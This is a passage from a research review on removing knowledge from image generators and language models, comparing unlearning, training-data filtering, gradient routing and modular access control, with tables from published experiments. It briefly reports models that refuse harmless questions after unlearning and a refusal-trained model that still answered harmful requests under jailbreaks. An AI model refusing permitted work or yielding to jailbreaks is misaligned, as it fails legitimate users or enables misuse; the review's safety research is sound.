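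Even so, the models showed the new fact in pictures much less often than they stated it in writing. This fits the gradient rule for fine-tuning, because generating text and generating pictures can give a layer similar inputs but use its output differently. That difference also explains why ReFACT can change pictures by editing only a text encoder. ReFACT sets its new value to change the encoder's final output, which the image generator receives, whereas the methods in UniKE set their new values to change the next word.

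Counting shared weights is therefore not enough to predict ripple effects. A developer also has to know whether the change reaches the other output in a form that affects it. Measures such as GradSim account for this, at least for small edits, because a gradient depends on every step between a weight and an answer.

### The missing experiment in image generators

No published experiment appears to have varied how entangled concepts are inside a diffusion model while keeping the target and the erasure method the same. The closest work is *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which separates concepts in a sparse autoencoder attached to the generator, not in the generator.

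Wang and colleagues erased the same targets from two generators with ESD, which allows a rough comparison. They estimated much more overlap for "castle" in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If overlap alone determined the damage, SDXL should have lost many more of the castle's neighbours, but ESD preserved about the same share in both models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the estimates may not be comparable between networks with different layers and text encoders.

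The claim that shared structure causes collateral damage in image generators therefore rests on correlations, the algebra of the edits, and an analogy with one experiment on small language models. Researchers could test it directly by using SGTM to train several generators on the same captioned pictures, reserving some parameters for pictures of horses more strictly in some generators than in others. They could then erase "horse" from all of them with the same method. If the claim is right, the generators that kept horses most separate should draw donkeys best after the erasure.

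## What this means for removing dangerous knowledge

Some biological knowledge can be used both to cure disease and to cause it. Making vaccines, for example, draws on some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call this the dual-use dilemma in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. A developer who can't separate the two uses has to offer both or withhold both.

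If an edit could delete only the dangerous knowledge, a developer could offer the edited model to everyone and even publish its weights, though nobody could then monitor how people use it. This plan assumes that dangerous knowledge is stored in a distinct part of the network, that an edit can reach all of it, and that the edit leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

None of these assumptions holds well for models trained in the usual way. Related facts share parameters, and facts unlearned in English often survive in other languages. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. When RMU's forerunner was used to remove hazardous biology, the model's accuracy on ordinary virology questions also fell to chance.

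### Where dangerous knowledge begins and ends

Even with a more precise editing method, it may be unclear what to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which combines many facts and skills, often from several fields. Each fact or skill may be harmless by itself. After one chemical synthesis is removed, a model might derive another from ordinary chemistry. After a software exploit is removed, it might reconstruct the exploit from basic programming concepts.

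*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* applies similar reasoning to single facts, counting a fact as removed only if the model can't derive it from what remains. By that standard, what a developer has to remove depends on how well the model reasons. Removing a few specialised papers may be enough to take a capability away from a weak model, while a stronger model with the same remaining knowledge could work out what was missing. Developers may therefore need to remove more from a future model than from today's.

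Barez and colleagues argue this from principle, without experiments of their own. Some evidence suggests that weak models are bad at combining facts. After ROME edits, GPT-J could usually recall every fact in a chain but rarely answered questions that required combining them. GPT-J dates from 2021, and current models reason far better, so its failures offer little reassurance about them.

The need to combine many parts can also help the developer. If a harmful project depends on one step that the model can neither derive nor look up, removing that step may be enough. Whether it is enough also depends on what the user can supply. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models without data on hazardous biology and found that they could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

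Removal could also weaken a model's own safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a related worry, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content removed, then taught the largest ones to refuse medical questions.

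A model trained on data with individual medical words removed refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. It could apparently recognise a subject it knew little about. But the filtered models struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer who filters out a whole field may therefore find it hard to make the model refuse only questions about the most dangerous part.

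### How far the image results carry over

You can check whether an image generator still draws horses by looking at its pictures, and any picture of a horse is a failure. Hazardous capabilities are harder to check because the harm comes from what someone could do with many answers together, and testing that directly would be dangerous. Researchers instead rely on substitutes such as multiple-choice tests, which can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing should score 25%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. Even a sound multiple-choice test doesn't measure other abilities that misuse may require, such as using tools.

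The successes with images may also overstate how well dangerous knowledge can be removed from language models. SurgUn removed cats from Stable Diffusion 1.5 while leaving most tigers and panthers recognisable, but it had a clear target because people agree on which animals are cats. There is no such agreement on whether a fact about how a virus spreads counts as dangerous, since a vaccine designer and an attacker may both need it. Developers also can't use the κ bound for image generators to work out how much biology a language model must lose.

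Edits to both image models and language models tend to damage concepts close to the target, and average scores hide this damage. A developer who removes hazardous virology knowledge from a language model should therefore test ordinary virology separately, just as a developer who erases horses from an image model should test whether it can still generate donkeys.

### Comparison with a model that never learned

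Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen the unwanted material, so the natural standard is a model trained from scratch on the same data without that material. It shows developers how a model without this knowledge behaves, which they might not guess, and how much related knowledge is lost just by leaving the material out.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, made this comparison for both language models and image generators. They measured the distance between an unlearned model $u$ and a never-trained model $r$ by letting each produce outputs for the same prompts and calculating how probable both models find them:

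$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

The first term is large when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the never-trained model's outputs, and the second term is large in the reverse case. A score of zero means the two models behave identically.

In the language experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of them with one of five methods. With every method, the unlearned model differed more from models never trained on those facts than those models differed from each other. When asked what one author's father did for a living, the models never trained on the facts made similar, plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. The unlearned models repeated a single word, produced gibberish, refused to answer, or gave answers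 to which the other models assigned very low probability.

The standard scores missed some of these failures. After gradient ascent on 1% of the facts, the usual measure of forgetting improved from −20.7 to −5.0, where 0 is best, but the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word.

The researchers removed one painter's style at a time from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The never-trained generators had no images in any of the three styles in their training data. In the table, "style removed" is the share of images in which a classifier did not find the unwanted style, and "other styles" is the share of images in other styles that the classifier recognised.

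| Generator | Style removed | Other styles | FADE: Monet | FADE: Picasso | FADE: Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 98% | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| ESD | 100% | 72–81% | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 98–100% | 66–76% | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 26–89% | 87–94% | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| Never trained on the style | 99–100% | 93% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

All three methods, and a fourth the researchers tested, left the generator less like a never-trained one than it was before unlearning. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the never-trained generators produced images in a different but consistent style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. ESD and EraseDiff produced images with no particular style.

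For dangerous knowledge, a high FADE score may not matter. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen behaves differently from one that was never trained on it, but the developer may be happy with either. FADE also has no upper limit and rises steeply when an edit makes ordinary guesses extremely improbable, so a high score isn't proof that the target survived. A low score doesn't guarantee safety either, because even a model never trained on the dangerous material might assemble a capability from harmless parts.

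The comparison is more useful for measuring side effects. The generators never trained on the three styles drew other styles recognisably in 93% of images, compared with 98% for the original, so not knowing the three styles lowered the rate by about five points. ESD removed only one style at a time but lowered the rate by a further 12 to 21 points, a loss that a better method might avoid.

### Filtering the training data

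A developer can filter the training data to produce a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from papers on hazardous biology and discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. For a smaller final stage, they also tried a less strict filter that kept flagged documents if a classifier rated them harmless.

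Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. On a version of WMDP's biology questions without answer choices, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But filtering can't fix a model that has already been trained, so each change to the filter requires retraining from scratch.

The effect on neighbouring science is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of ordinary biology because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That test could not have detected the kind of damage to virology that RMU's forerunner caused. The filter also discards a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

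Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Developers of biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse for other proteins. The removal was precise because viral proteins are a clear biological category, but researchers who study viruses for good reasons also lose these predictions.

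Filtering can also work on single words. Rathi and Radford compared discarding whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth as much compute to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained on filtered documents. To match their largest model trained with the medical words removed, it would need less than one seven-thousandth as much. On multiple-choice exams, removing words lowered scores slightly in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, and not at all in more distant ones.

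### Unlearning compared with filtering

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering and unlearning on the same task, again removing medicine, with biology as the neighbouring subject. The paper's own method, also called DETER, filters documents and suppresses medicine throughout training by taking one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps.

The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters. Each figure is the rise in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A higher figure is better for medicine and worse for the other subjects.

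| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Filtering words | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Every method harmed the model's knowledge of biology more than its general knowledge. RMU, which is applied after training, removed the most medicine but also did the most harm to biology. Compared with filtering documents alone, adding RMU increased the harm to biology by 0.69, while adding suppression during training increased it by only 0.15 and removed nearly as much medicine. The advantage of unlearning after training is that it takes little compute, because it works on a finished model.

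Filtering words looks less precise here than in Rathi and Radford's study. For each unit of medicine lost, the model lost about as much biology with word filtering (0.33) as with document filtering (0.35). The two studies used different amounts of filtering and different measures, so this doesn't settle which method is more precise.

DETER's advantage also depends on model size. In models with 113 million parameters, it harmed performance on biology slightly more than RMU did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models may not separate medicine from other subjects until late in training, so suppressing it early damages features the subjects share. This would fit the evidence that entanglement increases collateral damage, but they did not measure entanglement.

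### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

A developer can keep the dangerous text in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to parts of the network that are easy to delete. *Gradient Routing* and its refinement, SGTM, do this.

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to compare an SGTM model, whose biology part had been deleted, with two filters. The weak filter discarded only articles on biology, while the strict filter also discarded those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the compute penalty for each subject. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute.

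| Subject | Weak filter | SGTM | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | 5% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology. Going from 95% to 99% removal cuts the equivalent training fivefold, from 5% of the original to 1%. But SGTM also removed much more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the weak filter did. The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more text about general subjects.

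Even the weak filter, which discarded no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, caused a 7% loss in those subjects. A model that learns less biology also learns less about related subjects, so no method is likely to avoid the loss completely.

The older form of gradient routing was far less efficient. Its losses at the end of training were about the same as the weak-filter model's losses a fifth of the way through. Shilov and colleagues found a similar ranking of SGTM and the filters when they removed military history instead of biology, so the trade-off isn't specific to biology.

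In principle, SGTM yields two models from one training run: a full version for trusted users and a safer one with the reserved part deleted. But with the settings used in the table, even the full version was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser settings lowered that penalty to 30%, but they also lowered the penalty after deletion to 88%. The developer therefore has to weigh how capable the full version is against how thoroughly deletion removes the knowledge.

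Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. After a single training run, a developer can switch modules on or off to offer up to 16 combinations. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, five versions closely matched five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much training compute in total.

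GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while GRAM did only as well as one 60% of the way through. GRAM was still far from removing the knowledge completely, although part of what remains is probably general skill with language. Roland and colleagues tested the knowledge GRAM was meant to keep on a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers, so their main results don't show how removing virology affected ordinary biology. They acknowledge that harmful and useful capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap substantially.

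### Leaving the knowledge in place

Refusals and access controls can work without removing knowledge, so the model's knowledge of neighbouring science can remain intact. Refusals are easy to train but imprecise. After refusal training, Mistral-7B still answered most harmful requests that were not in its training data under some jailbreaks. Models can also start refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, as happened after Safe Unlearning.

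Access control gives different users different capabilities. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory might use the full model while the public uses a restricted one. Because filtered models can use facts in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

These arrangements require the company to verify its users and keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, anyone can bypass the company's checks, so a restricted version protects against misuse only if the dangerous knowledge is really missing from it.

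### How much biology to give up

Some researchers accept losing some useful science to make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters to remove too much because they worried more about missing a hazardous document than about losing a harmless one. Rathi and Radford call filtering a "blunt instrument" and say it is hard to get right for dual-use information, but they still consider it the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

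Others object that the loss falls on the people who most need the knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning dual-use information could strongly affect its beneficial uses, citing security professionals who need detailed information about vulnerabilities. Roland and colleagues argue that withholding capable models forfeits their benefits, and see access control as a way to avoid this loss. Shilov and colleagues likewise propose giving trusted users the full version for medical research and biosecurity.

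Both sides can agree about models that a company hosts itself. Rathi and Radford also suggest a filtered version for the public and a full version for trusted users. They add that a developer could train the filtered model on the missing material with fairly little compute instead of starting again.

The disagreement is harder to settle for models with published weights, where one version has to serve everyone. A strict filter like the one in the Wikipedia experiment would leave a medical researcher with a model that knew much less medicine. A weaker filter would preserve most of that knowledge but would also leave more information that a capable model might use to rebuild the dangerous part. The right choice depends on how much removing the knowledge would hinder an attacker and how much it would slow legitimate research. The experiments measure exam scores and the probability of correct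 text, which are only indirect evidence of either.
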